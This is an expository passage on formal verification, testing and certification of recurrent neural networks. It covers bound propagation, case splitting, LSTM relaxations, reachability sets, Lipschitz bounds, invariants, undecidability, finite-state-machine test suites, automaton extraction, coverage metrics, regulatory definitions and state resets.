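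Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, set out how to turn these lines into a proof. To find an upper bound on a score, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each unit by its upper line if the unit has a positive weight in the expression so far, and by its lower line if the weight is negative. When it reaches the first step, only the starting state and the inputs remain:

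$$s \;\le\; c + \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \cdot x_t.$$

The vectors $a_t$ and the constant $c$, which includes the effect of the starting state, are now known. If each input can move by at most $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean distance, the worst case adds $\varepsilon \lVert a_t \rVert$ to the upper bound on a class's score for each step $t$. A similar calculation gives a lower bound. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bound for every other class, no permitted disturbance can change the answer.

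Comparing separate bounds on two scores can fail to prove that one is always higher, even when it is. Suppose the scores are $1 + z$ and $0.5 + z$, where the disturbance $z$ lies between −1 and 1. The first is always higher by 0.5, but its lower bound is 0 and the second's upper bound is 1.5, so comparing these bounds cannot prove it. Bounding the decision margin, which is the difference between the scores, avoids this problem because $z$ cancels.

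### Why the bounds become too wide

Even when the update is linear, careless bounds can grow while the true set of states does not. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, each between −1 and 1, and each update rotates it by 45 degrees. The possible states fill a square, and after one step they fill the same square standing on a corner. A verifier that stores only a lower and an upper limit for each number has to enclose this in an upright square $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. The next step rotates that larger square, so the verifier's bounds widen by the same factor again.

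| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each number, according to the verifier | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| True limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After ten steps the bound is 32 times too wide, although the true set is the original square again. Suppose the system is unsafe when a number exceeds 10. After seven steps the verifier's bound is 11.3, so it can't prove the system safe, even though no number ever exceeds 1.41. Working backwards to the inputs prevents this particular error, because the verifier multiplies the rotations together before it calculates any worst case.

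Approximating the nonlinear units adds error to the computed bounds at every step, and the recurrent weights carry that error forward. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by 1.2 and adds 0.03. The total is 0.78 after ten steps and 35 after thirty. If each step instead multiplies the existing error by 0.8, the total never exceeds 0.15, which is one reason contraction makes proofs easier. Accumulated error can also cause new error, because it widens the range of values a ReLU might receive. A wider range is more likely to include 0, and a ReLU whose input range includes 0 adds error of its own.

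### Splitting cases

A verifier can remove slack by splitting a range. If a ReLU's input lies between −0.04 and 0.09, the verifier treats −0.04 to 0 and 0 to 0.09 as two cases and can represent the ReLU exactly in each. It must prove the property in both. Splitting $k$ units in every combination gives $2^k$ cases, so it matters which units the verifier splits.

Lin and Hong chose which units to split by estimating how strongly each one affects the correct class's score. They split units at early steps first, because a tighter range there tightens every later range. They allowed at most 31 splits, enough to split five units in every combination, but a network of 64 units running for 32 steps has 2,048 units when unrolled.

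The test raised the size of the disturbance in steps of 0.001 until ordinary linear bounds from POPQORN, a 2019 verifier, failed, and then checked whether splitting could prove that case. The table gives the number of successes out of 50 for 64-unit networks that read CIFAR-10 photographs in 8 to 32 pieces.

| Steps | 8 | 12 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 32 | 26 | 12 | 12 |
| Tanh network | 30 | 15 | 11 | 4 |

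On pen strokes of 45 steps, splitting proved only 3 more cases for the ReLU network of this size and 6 more for the tanh network. On small LSTMs of 4 to 32 units, it proved 8 to 15 more of 50 cases at seven steps. The decline with length is expected, because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the slack from a longer run.

These rates count a success whenever splitting proved robustness at a disturbance just 0.001 larger than the ordinary bounds could handle, so they are not overall success rates. Lin and Hong did not measure how much further splitting could go. Splitting always took longer than the ordinary bounds alone, and the extra time was greater for tanh networks, where the verifier has to fit new lines to the curve in every case.

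### Enclosing an LSTM

An LSTM's outputs are harder to bound because it multiplies two quantities that both vary, as in $\sigma(a)\tanh(b)$. This product forms a curved surface over a rectangle of possible values of $a$ and $b$, and the verifier has to fit one plane above the surface and another below it.

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that POPQORN handled only a limited number of units and that its bounds could be very loose. Cert-RNN (2021) tightened the bounds by treating different shapes of the surface separately. Prover, also from 2021, uses linear programming to fit each plane as closely as possible to the surface at a set of sample points. The surface may still cross a plane between those points, which would invalidate the proof, so Prover checks for this and shifts the plane if necessary.

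Lin, Chen and colleagues built a verifier called DeepPrism that chooses both planes together. It minimises a weighted sum of the planes' tilt and the gap between them at the centre of the rectangle. That gap times the rectangle's area is the volume between the planes, so a small gap means little wasted space. The researchers compared DeepPrism with Prover and RNN-Guard, a 2023 method, on LSTMs that read images of handwritten digits in four or seven pieces. Each input value could change by up to 0.012. The last three columns give the percentage of cases each tool verified.

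| Steps | Units per layer | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism took 11% to 22% longer than Prover, and RNN-Guard took more than three times as long as DeepPrism. Going from four steps to seven lowered every score considerably. Wider networks were easier to verify here, whereas in Lin and Hong's widest networks, splitting allowed fewer additional cases to be verified. These findings are compatible because a wider network may produce larger margins, which help any verifier, but it also has more units, so a few splits remove less of the slack.

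Dividing the rectangle under the surface into smaller pieces lets DeepPrism verify even more cases. For the two-layer network and a disturbance of 0.020, it verified 18% of cases with two triangles and 64% with sixteen rectangles, though using sixteen rectangles took about 2.7 times as long.

The share of cases that can be verified falls quickly as the disturbance grows. On a set of spoken commands with 35 possible words, DeepPrism verified 46% of cases with noise at −100 decibels and 3% at −80, which is ten times the amplitude. On film reviews, it verified 84% of cases at a disturbance of 0.05 and 2% at 0.15. We can't tell how much of the decline is due to fragile networks and how much to loose bounds, because a proof can fail even when no harmful disturbance exists. To separate the two, one would have to attack the unverified cases and count how often the network's answer changes.

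All of these networks are tiny by current standards. They have at most 128 units and run for at most 45 steps, while each recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid stores about 550,000 numbers and reads thousands of tokens. Some general-purpose tools accept recurrent networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, is based on a library that supports both recurrent networks and transformers. This support does not show whether the tool's bounds would still be useful after a thousand steps.

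### Exact sets in a closed loop

Local robustness assumes that the inputs can vary freely around a recording, but in a closed loop they depend on the model's earlier outputs. A verifier could ignore this dependence and allow any input within fixed limits. Its proofs would still be valid, but they would have to cover many runs that can't happen.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep the connection by computing the set of all pairs of a possible first state of the system and the state it leads to $t$ steps later. They describe each set as a hybrid zonotope, which is the set of points reached from a centre by adding multiples of certain fixed vectors, subject to some linear equations. Some multipliers can take any value from −1 to 1, and others can only be −1 or 1. Rotating such a set just rotates its vectors, so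 the set does not grow as the squares did in the earlier example. The two-valued multipliers, one for each ReLU unit whose input could have either sign, represent the bend in the ReLU exactly.

The main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four units imitates the carts, and another with eight units imitates a controller that pushes them towards a resting position. The system runs for up to five time points, 0.1 seconds apart. For starting positions and speeds within a small box, the number of ReLUs with an uncertain sign rose from three at the second time point to nine at the fifth. Nine two-valued multipliers allow at most 512 combinations, which is manageable, but 90 would allow about $10^{27}$.

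To limit this growth, Zhang and Xu let the user decide how many ReLUs to represent exactly. The method encloses each of the others in a triangle of area $-lu/2$ around the bend, which takes less computation, and keeps the exact form for the units whose triangles would be largest. In the cart example, the sets computed with only two exact ReLUs were larger than the exact sets but contained them, as a valid proof requires. The method never writes out the unrolled network, but the description of the set grows with every uncertain ReLU, so its size still depends on $T$.

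A set of pairs can also be used in reverse. Zhang and Xu chose an unsafe region and computed every starting position in their box from which the carts would be in that region at the fifth time point. If the sets are exact, this can produce actual unsafe runs when a safety proof fails. With approximate sets, an apparent unsafe run may not exist, so someone has to simulate it to check.

The result has two limits that matter for real controllers. The proof assumes that both networks start with their hidden states at zero, although Zhang and Xu say that the method extends easily to other starting states. The proof is also about a network that imitates the carts, so it would apply to the physical carts only if someone bounded the difference between the network and the carts.

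### Bounds on sensitivity

A different kind of proof limits how much the output can change, without saying what it will be. A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for a model over $T$ steps if the outputs of any two runs satisfy

$$\lVert y_T - y'_T \rVert \le L \sqrt{\lVert h_0 - h'_0 \rVert^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - x'_t \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the output is the decision margin and $L = 2$. A decision with a margin of 0.1 can't flip unless the square root on the right reaches 0.05. Errors of 0.01 in one input number at each of 25 steps would bring it to 0.05, since $0.01\sqrt{25} = 0.05$.

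Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, compute a Lipschitz constant $L$ for tanh networks. The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so if a unit's input differs between two runs by $d$, its output differs by between 0 and $d$. They write this as an inequality for every unit at every step of the unrolled network. They then solve a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can handle, to find the smallest $L$ that this method can derive from all the inequalities together.

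Unlike local robustness, the result holds for all inputs, and it covers differences in the starting state. Hamelbeck and Schiffer point out that the guarantee on outputs for recurrent equilibrium networks does not cover the starting state. They consider this omission important for controllers that restart their model often, because the effect of a wrong starting state then never has time to fade.

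They tested the method on 100 networks trained to predict the water levels in three connected tanks. To see how close each bound was to the truth, they used gradient ascent to search for the pair of runs with the largest ratio of output change to input change. At a length of one step, the proved bound was less than 1% above the largest ratio found. For long sequences, up to 100 steps, it was about 30% above. A 30% overestimate makes the guaranteed safe disturbance only about 23% smaller.

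For the same networks, the largest ratio among ten million random pairs of inputs was always below the one that gradient ascent found, and the gap grew with the length of the sequence. In the worst pairs for long sequences, the inputs were identical at first and differed only near the end. Random noise rarely takes this form, so testing with it would make a network look less sensitive than it is.

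The bound was largest for short sequences and levelled off after about ten steps, as the influence of the starting state died out. But Hamelbeck and Schiffer had trained these networks with a penalty that kept the largest stretch factor of the recurrent matrix below 1, so all of them contracted. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence about networks with lasting memories. If disturbances in a network keep growing, no single $L$ works for every sequence length.

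In the tanh unit with a self-weight of 2, each step with zero input doubles a small difference between states at the boundary between the two basins of attraction. The smallest valid $L$ is therefore at least 1,024 for ten steps and about a million for twenty. Nearly every starting state is far from that boundary and quite insensitive to small changes, but $L$ must still be this large because the bound has to hold for all of them.

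### Invariants

All of these methods need more work as $T$ grows, or a new calculation for each $T$. An invariant avoids this. It is a set of states $I$ that a run cannot leave once it is inside, and a proof based on it has three parts:

1. Every starting state in $H_0$ is in $I$.
2. If $h$ is in $I$ and $x$ is a permitted input, then $f(h, x)$ is also in $I$.
3. Every output that the model can give from a state in $I$ has the required property.

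The property then holds at every time step by induction. The second part involves only one step, so the verifier must enclose one copy of the network instead of $T$ copies.

For the tanh unit with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, let $I$ be all states from 0.71 to 1. From any state in $I$, the next state is at least $\tanh(2 \times 0.71 - 0.5) \approx 0.726$ and at most 1, so it is also in $I$. A unit that starts in $I$ therefore outputs "yes" forever, whatever permitted inputs it receives. This calculation proves the all-time claim made at the start.

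The difficulty is finding $I$. The set of all positive states fails the second part of the proof, even though "yes" means a positive state, because an input of −0.5 takes a state of 0.1 to about −0.29. The unit never reaches 0.1 from +0.957 under these inputs, but the one-step check covers every state in the set, including those the unit can't reach. The proof works only with a smaller set whose lower limit is between about 0.59 and 0.80. With inputs down to −0.6, no set of positive states works, because the claim is false.

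For a simple Mamba channel, an invariant is easy to find. The channel's update is $h_t = (1 - g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, with the gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1, so each new state is a weighted average of the old state and the input. If the state starts between −1 and 1 and every input is in that range, the state therefore always stays in it.

An automatic verifier could easily miss this. Suppose it takes the gate to be between 0.1 and 0.9 and bounds the two terms separately. Each term can be as large as 0.9, so the verifier's limit for the next state is 1.8. Repeating the calculation raises the limit to 2.52 and eventually toward 9. The error comes from letting $g_t$ be 0.1 in one term and 0.9 in the other. Even the correct limit applies only to a single channel whose inputs already have a known bound, and an upper layer's inputs depend on every layer below it.

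In 2020, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz published a method that automatically searches for invariants of recurrent networks. According to Zhang and Xu, this approach replaces the recurrent network with a smaller feed-forward one that allows at least as many behaviours. They say it scales better than unrolling but can end without an answer because its approximations are too loose.

### What no algorithm can decide

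No search for invariants can succeed on every network for which the claim is true. Bollig presents a theorem about recurrent networks with ReLU units, rational weights and exact arithmetic, which read a string of symbols and end with a score between 0 and 1. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some string gives a score of at least one half.

The underlying reason is that these networks can simulate any computer. One number can hold a whole list of bits if its decimal digits are 1 for each 0 and 3 for each 1. The list 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313. The network can use this number as a stack, a list that changes only at its front:

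- To add a 0 at the front, it divides by 10 and adds 0.1, which gives 0.1313.
- To read the front bit, it multiplies by 10, subtracts 2 and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. This gives 0 for 0.1313 and 1 for 0.313.
- To remove the front bit, it multiplies by 10 and subtracts the first digit, which turns 0.1313 back into 0.313.

Clipping needs only two ReLUs, since it equals $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(z - 1)$. Two stacks can represent the tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with one stack for each side of the current position. A network can then run any program, advancing it as symbols arrive, whatever they are, and give a high score only once the program has stopped. Some string therefore gets a high score if and only if the program eventually stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

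The theorem depends on runs of unlimited length. For a fixed $T$, a ReLU network has finitely many on-off patterns, so an algorithm can always settle the question, though it may be slow. Networks with smooth units are less well understood. Bollig considers feed-forward networks that may use tanh and sigmoid units along with ReLUs and a logarithmic variant of them. He shows that deciding every question about these networks in his specification language is equivalent to a problem Tarski posed about the exponential function, and nobody knows whether an algorithm for that problem exists.

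The two results mean that any valid method for checking claims about all time steps will fail to give an answer for some networks, however much computing power it has. One can still prove things about a particular network, as with the tanh unit.

### What finite precision changes

On real hardware, the stack soon runs out of room, because a 32-bit number can hold only about seven bits stored in this way. The hardware also limits the model to finitely many states, so an algorithm could in principle follow every transition between them and answer any question about the model's behavior over all time, but there are usually far too many states to do this.

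Finite precision also means that a proof may not hold for the deployed model, because most verifiers treat the model's arithmetic as exact, while the deployed model rounds. Suppose a verifier proves that the correct class always scores at least 0.000001 higher than any other. If rounding can change the scores by 0.00001, the deployed model may still choose the wrong class.

The organisers of VNN-COMP had to deal with this when two tools disagreed. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that broke the rules of the problem by no more than a small tolerance. In principle, one tool could then correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted a slightly looser version of it. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to obey the rules exactly, and the organisers computed the output themselves with fixed software. If the output counted as a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001,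 the tool still earned full points, but its counterexample couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a boundary can still depend on the details of the arithmetic.

In a recurrent model, the verifier also has to allow for rounding errors that the state carries into later steps. An invariant still holds if its margin at each step is larger than the rounding error. In the tanh example, states from 0.71 to 1 lead to states of at least 0.726, so the proof still holds with a downward error of up to 0.015 per step. Rounding a number of this size to BF16 changes it by at most 0.002. Even if the software rounds both the sum inside the tanh and the result, the total error stays well below 0.015. The unit will therefore keep outputting "yes" in BF16, whatever order the processor adds the terms in.

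## What must testing and certification cover?

Most recurrent models are too large for a proof like this one, so developers rely mainly on tests. The simplest test set is a list of single inputs, each with a correct answer, and the tester resets the model before every input. This is enough for a look-up table, but it tests a recurrent model only from its starting hidden state.

When the parity machine starts at "even", it outputs "even" for a 0 and "odd" for a 1. Both outputs are correct, and these are the only single inputs to test. A machine with no memory that always outputs "even" for 0 and "odd" for 1 would pass the same two tests, but its final output is wrong for half of all longer strings.

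A real network has many more states. A hidden state of 256 numbers with 16 bits each can take up to $2^{4096}$ values, a number with 1,234 digits. Most of these may be unreachable, as in the sentiment networks whose states stayed close to a single curve, but a tester usually can't tell which ones. Counting histories instead of states doesn't help much. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion triples.

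### Testing a finite-state machine

Engineers have long had to test machines with memory, such as telephone exchanges and process controllers. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, proved that a finite set of tests can sometimes show whether such a machine is correct. *A Formal Introduction to Model-Based Testing* (Peleska, 2008) states the theorem in its modern form. The specification must be a machine with $n$ states, the machine under test must always start in the same state, and the tester must know that the machine under test has at most $m$ states.

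Each test string then has three parts:

1. The beginning takes the machine to one of the specification's states and may also try one input there.
2. The middle is any string of up to $m - n$ inputs.
3. The ending is a string whose outputs reveal which state the machine has reached.

The suite contains every combination of these parts. For the parity machine, the ending can be a single 0, because the machine outputs "even" in one state and "odd" in the other. If the machine under test has at most two states, the middle is empty. After we drop any test that is only the start of a longer one, three tests remain.

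| Test | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| 00 | even, even |
| 100 | odd, odd, odd |
| 110 | odd, even, even |

Any two-state machine that passes these tests gives the correct parity for strings of every length. It outputs "even" for a 0 at the start and "odd" for a 0 after a 1, so it must use both of its states, and its output for a 0 shows which state it was in when it read that 0. The last 0 of each test therefore shows which state the machine entered after reading the previous digit.

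Without the endings, the suite could miss errors. The string 0101 uses all four of the machine's transitions, but it would not expose a machine that answers the last digit correctly and then moves to the wrong state, which Chow calls a transfer error. In a process-control design with five states and four inputs, his method needed 48 tests and found an error that a suite covering every transition could have missed.

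A network's outputs are usually numbers, so a tester has to accept answers that are close to the correct one. This can make two states hard to tell apart. If the tolerance is 0.3, an output of 0.5 is acceptable whether the specification requires 0.2 or 0.8. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) proves that complete test suites still exist when outputs only have to be similar, provided the endings separate the states strongly enough to avoid such overlaps.

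### The cost of extra states

The middle strings are there to catch faults hidden in states that the specification doesn't have. With two possible inputs and 20 extra states, the number of middle strings is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{20} = 2^{21} - 1 = 2{,}097{,}151.$$

For the parity machine with $k$ extra states, the suite has $3 \times 2^k$ tests after we remove the redundant ones, or about 3.1 million when $k$ is 20. A computer could run these easily, but each further state doubles the number. The number grows much faster with a larger input alphabet. With 50,000 possible tokens, two extra states require 2.5 billion middle strings.

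The number of tests needed grows exponentially, however cleverly they are chosen. For example, a faulty machine might report parity correctly unless the first 20 digits of its input match one particular string, in which case it gets the 20th answer wrong. It needs only 20 extra states to track the match. There are $2^{20}$ such machines, one for each string, and a test exposes only the machine whose string it begins with, so catching all of them takes at least 1,048,576 tests.

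Peleska calls a general version of this the time-bomb problem. A system may work for an unknown number of cycles and then fail when a hidden condition arises, such as a counter overflow. One of the small recurrent networks described earlier failed similarly when its running sum went wrong at about 2,700 digits.

The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on the limit $m$ being correct. In Chow's method the limit comes from human judgement, and in his three applications he assumed no extra states. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) objects that testers who can't see inside a system usually have no sensible way to justify a small limit, since one extra true-or-false variable can double the number of states. If a parity machine has five such variables that its tester doesn't know about, it may have 64 states instead of two. The suite would then need $3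 \times 2^{62}$ tests, or about $10^{19}$. The paper proposes a different assumption about faults, under which a guarantee can cover machines with many more extra states, but the tester still has to justify that assumption.

The hardware limits how many states a network can have, but Peleska considers that limit far too large to be useful for this kind of testing. A state of 4,096 bits, for example, can take 2^4096 different values.

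### Replacing the network with an automaton

Perhaps only a few of those states matter. If a network behaves like a machine with ten states, a tester could find that machine and check it instead of the network. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried this with networks that read a string and accept or reject it.

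Their method uses L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for building an automaton (a finite-state machine) from the answers to two kinds of query. To answer a membership query, one runs the network on a string and records whether the network accepts it. To answer an equivalence query, one must decide whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string, and supply a counterexample if it doesn't.

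Nobody can run a network on every string, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer to an equivalence query. They divide the network's hidden states into regions, very coarsely at first, and map which region each input leads to. Sometimes two strings reach the same region but lead to different states of the proposed automaton. Some continuation of both strings will then get different answers from the automaton but the same answer from the map. Running the network on both continued strings shows which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, L* receives a counterexample and proposes a new one, and if the map is wrong, the method splits the region. The process stops when the automaton and the map agree.

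The method worked well in some tests. It recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven networks trained on simple standard languages. From networks of 50 to 500 units trained on random ten-state automata, it mostly extracted automata with 10 or 11 states. These agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random strings of up to 1,000 letters.

The method was also good at finding errors. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within a few seconds, Weiss and colleagues found that it accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But extraction failed on this network. After about three minutes, the method had proposed an automaton with 134 states that did little better than guessing on the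 training strings.

An automaton can agree with the map and still not match the network. In one experiment, the method accepted a two-state automaton that was a poor match. No algorithm can decide, for every network with exact arithmetic, whether a given automaton matches it. Such an algorithm could compare a network with the automaton that rejects every string, and so determine whether the network accepts any string at all, which Bollig shows is undecidable.

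### Checking the replacement

Once engineers have a small automaton, they can check claims about runs of any length. An automaton with ten states and three letters has only 30 transitions, so software can follow them all. If the automaton violates a claim, the software produces a string that the engineers can try on the network. If the network also violates the claim on that string, they have found a real fault. Otherwise, the automaton is inaccurate, and they can use the string to improve it.

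If the automaton satisfies the claim, the conclusion about the network is only statistical. If the network and the automaton agree on 1,000 randomly chosen strings, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.3% of strings, because a higher rate would produce at least one disagreement in a sample of that size more than 95% of the time. A device that handles 10,000 strings a day could still disagree with its automaton about 30 times a day.

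The figure also applies only to strings chosen in the same way as the test strings. Random strings of letters and digits hardly ever look like email addresses, so a high rate of agreement on them is weak evidence of agreement on near-misses such as "25.net". Even very large test sets can miss errors. Weiss and colleagues cite an LSTM-based system for writing out numbers that made no errors on 22 million training examples or 2.2 million further ones, but made occasional errors on a new set of 240,000.

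### Measuring which states the tests visit

Another approach is to keep the network and measure how many of its states the tests reach. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) develops this for speech recognition. It runs the training recordings through the network, starting from a zero state each time, and saves every hidden state. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the few directions in which these states vary most. *DeepCruiser* then divides each direction into equal intervals to form a grid of cells. Three directions with ten intervals each would give 1,000 cells.

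A test set can be measured by the share of the cells seen in training that it visits, the share of the transitions between cells that it covers, and the number of visits it makes to cells just outside the range seen in training, where a fault may be more likely. To raise these numbers, the tool alters recordings, for example by adding background noise or changing the volume. If an altered recording produces a very different transcript, the tool reports a defect. If the recording reaches new cells without a defect, the tool keeps it and alters it further. Du, Xie and colleagues report that tests that increased coverage helped find defects in a speech-to-text system.

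DeepStellar, a tool from 2019, uses the same idea. *DeepCover* (2024) summarises DeepStellar's five measures, which include extra weight for rarely visited states and transitions. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists two later tools for recurrent networks, TestRNN and RNN-Test. RNN-Test measures coverage of an LSTM's hidden and cell vectors separately. This seems sensible, since a closed output gate can keep the cell's contents out of the hidden vector for many steps.

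Full coverage would leave much unproved, because visiting one state in a cell doesn't test the others. Suppose the range of the tanh unit with a self-weight of 2 is divided into five intervals. The middle interval, from −0.2 to 0.2, contains both +0.01 and −0.01. With zero input, one of these states ends at "yes" and the other at "no", but a test from either would mark the cell as covered. If 1,000 cells divided up all the values of a 4,096-bit state, each cell would contain about $2^{4086}$ values on average.

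The grid also leaves out directions in which the state varies little, even if the output depends on them. The transition measures have the weakness that Chow identified, since using a transition once doesn't show that it led to the right state. A high coverage score is therefore weak evidence of safety, but developers can still use a low score to see that their tests have missed behaviour that occurred in training.

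### What "the same input" means to a regulator

Tests count toward certification when a regulator accepts them as evidence, and the regulator's definitions affect what a developer has to test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 FDA discussion paper, calls an algorithm "locked" if it does not change with use and gives "the same result each time the same input is applied". The paper's examples are static look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. The algorithms the FDA had approved until then were typically locked.

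The definition doesn't mention internal state, so whether a recurrent model is locked depends on what counts as its input. The parity machine isn't locked if the input is the current digit, because it can give either of two answers to a 1, but it is locked if the input is the whole string since the last reset, because the same string always gives the same answer.

The FDA probably meant "locked" to exclude learning, not memory. The paper contrasts locked algorithms with adaptive ones, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process, and raises the concern that an update could change the output for "a given set of inputs". The FDA's accompanying statement describes locked algorithms as ones that don't continually adapt or learn with use. On this reading, a recurrent model with fixed weights can be locked if the whole sequence is treated as its input.

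This reading works well for a model that resets before each patient, but not for a bedside monitor that runs for weeks without a reset. The monitor's input is everything it has received since it was switched on. That history will never occur twice, so nobody could observe the monitor giving different results for the same input. It would be locked by definition, even if it responded very differently to two similar heartbeats.

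A model with fixed weights can still learn. DeltaNet's update is a simple learning rule, and in the experiments on tables, models with fixed weights learned to label new rows from earlier ones. A device built on such a model could satisfy the definition of "locked" and still adapt to each hospital's data until someone reset its state. In its paper, the FDA proposes monitoring devices in real use. For a device like this, the monitoring would need to record when the state was last reset.

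In Issue 2 of its concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts machine-learning applications into levels. Level 1 covers applications that enhance human capabilities. This describes an application's purpose, so a recurrent model and a look-up table could both fall under Level 1. EASA also sets out "learning assurance", meaning evidence that training has produced a system that meets its requirements. If the evidence for a recurrent model came only from short recordings that all begin at a zero state, it would not cover most of a long flight.

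### What a certificate must state

A certificate for a recurrent model must therefore cover more than the tests the model passed. The tanh unit is small enough for a complete example. The property to certify is that its output stays "yes", which can be guaranteed in two ways.

| | Unlimited run | Short runs with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.71 or higher | 0.957 |
| Inputs | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
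| Run length | any | 10 steps |
| Reset rule | none needed | to 0.957 after every tenth step |
| Rounding error per step | up to 0.015 | up to 0.003 |
| Alarm | state below 0.71 | state below 0.25 |

The guarantee needs every line of the table. A unit that starts at −0.957 answers "no" from the first step, so a guarantee is meaningless unless it specifies the starting state. The input limits in the first column rule out inputs of −0.6, which would reverse the answer at the twelfth step. For a model in a closed loop, the limits must also allow for inputs that its own outputs cause, such as a car's camera images after the controller turns the wheel.

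In exact arithmetic, the unit in the second column could safely run for 11 steps. But its state would be down to 0.15 by then, and a downward error of 0.003 at each step would make it negative. The certificate therefore allows only ten steps. It should also specify the number format and the software, because changing either can change the error.

The alarm checks whether the certificate's own assumptions hold. Suppose the unit in the first column receives inputs of −0.6, which are outside the stated limits. Its state falls below 0.71 at the fifth step, but its output stays "yes" until the twelfth. Monitoring the state doesn't always give a warning, because a single input of −2.0 reverses the unit at once, so the system has to check its inputs as well.

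For a large model, the certificate's entries would have to come from tests instead of proofs, and should be marked as such. The certified run length should be no longer than the longest run tested. The alarm might use the size of the state. On the mathematical texts that Lu and colleagues gave to Mamba-2, an alarm set at a norm of 200 would go off between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. Another model would need a different threshold, because training with state passing produces larger, harmless states. An alarm based only on size can also miss a problem, as in the linear-attention model whose state drifted in direction. *DeepCover* instead uses a state machine extracted from the network to predict errors while the network runs.

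### What a reset destroys

The second column of the table shows why resets are attractive. If a unit is reset every ten steps, a guarantee for ten steps holds for all time. When a model is too large for an all-time proof, regular resets may be the only way to keep its runs within the length that someone has checked.

But the tanh unit is useful mainly because it can remember one bit, and this reset sets that bit to "yes" every ten steps, erasing any "no" that an earlier input had stored. A parity machine that goes back to "even" in the middle of a string is wrong from then on if it has read an odd number of 1s, which happens for half of all strings. A controller that resets halfway through a manoeuvre may be more dangerous than one that continues from a slightly unusual state.

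The best time to reset a model is when the old information no longer matters, for example between patients or unrelated documents. If a task has no such break, a system can reset the model and replay its most recent inputs, as R2D2 does with its burn-in. Replay works best for models that forget quickly, but such a model would soon forget an unusual state even without a reset. Replaying the last few hundred inputs does little for a model that depends on something from 10,000 steps ago.

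Another option is to correct the state without erasing it. Every ten steps, the tanh unit could move to +0.957 if its state is positive and to −0.957 if it is negative. This removes accumulated errors and preserves the stored bit. The certificate would have to permit both starting states, and the tester would have to test from both. Designers must also know which states stand for which memories. They know this for one unit, but no comparable list of valid states is available for a layer of a large language model.

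A reset must also be complete. In a hybrid model, clearing the recurrent state but leaving the attention cache creates a combination that ordinary runs don't produce. When Afendulev and colleagues did this, the models could still retrieve facts but almost always lost the language of the answer. Chow's theorem also requires a complete reset, since it assumes that every test begins in the same state.

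Resets during testing can hide faults. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing* points out that a fault in an extra state may appear only after a long sequence of inputs, and a reset cuts that sequence into shorter ones. A tester who reset the model every 1,000 steps would have missed the failure in the network that failed at 2,700 digits. Such a fault may never matter if the deployed model resets at least that often, but a model that runs for a week between resets needs some tests that run for a week without one.
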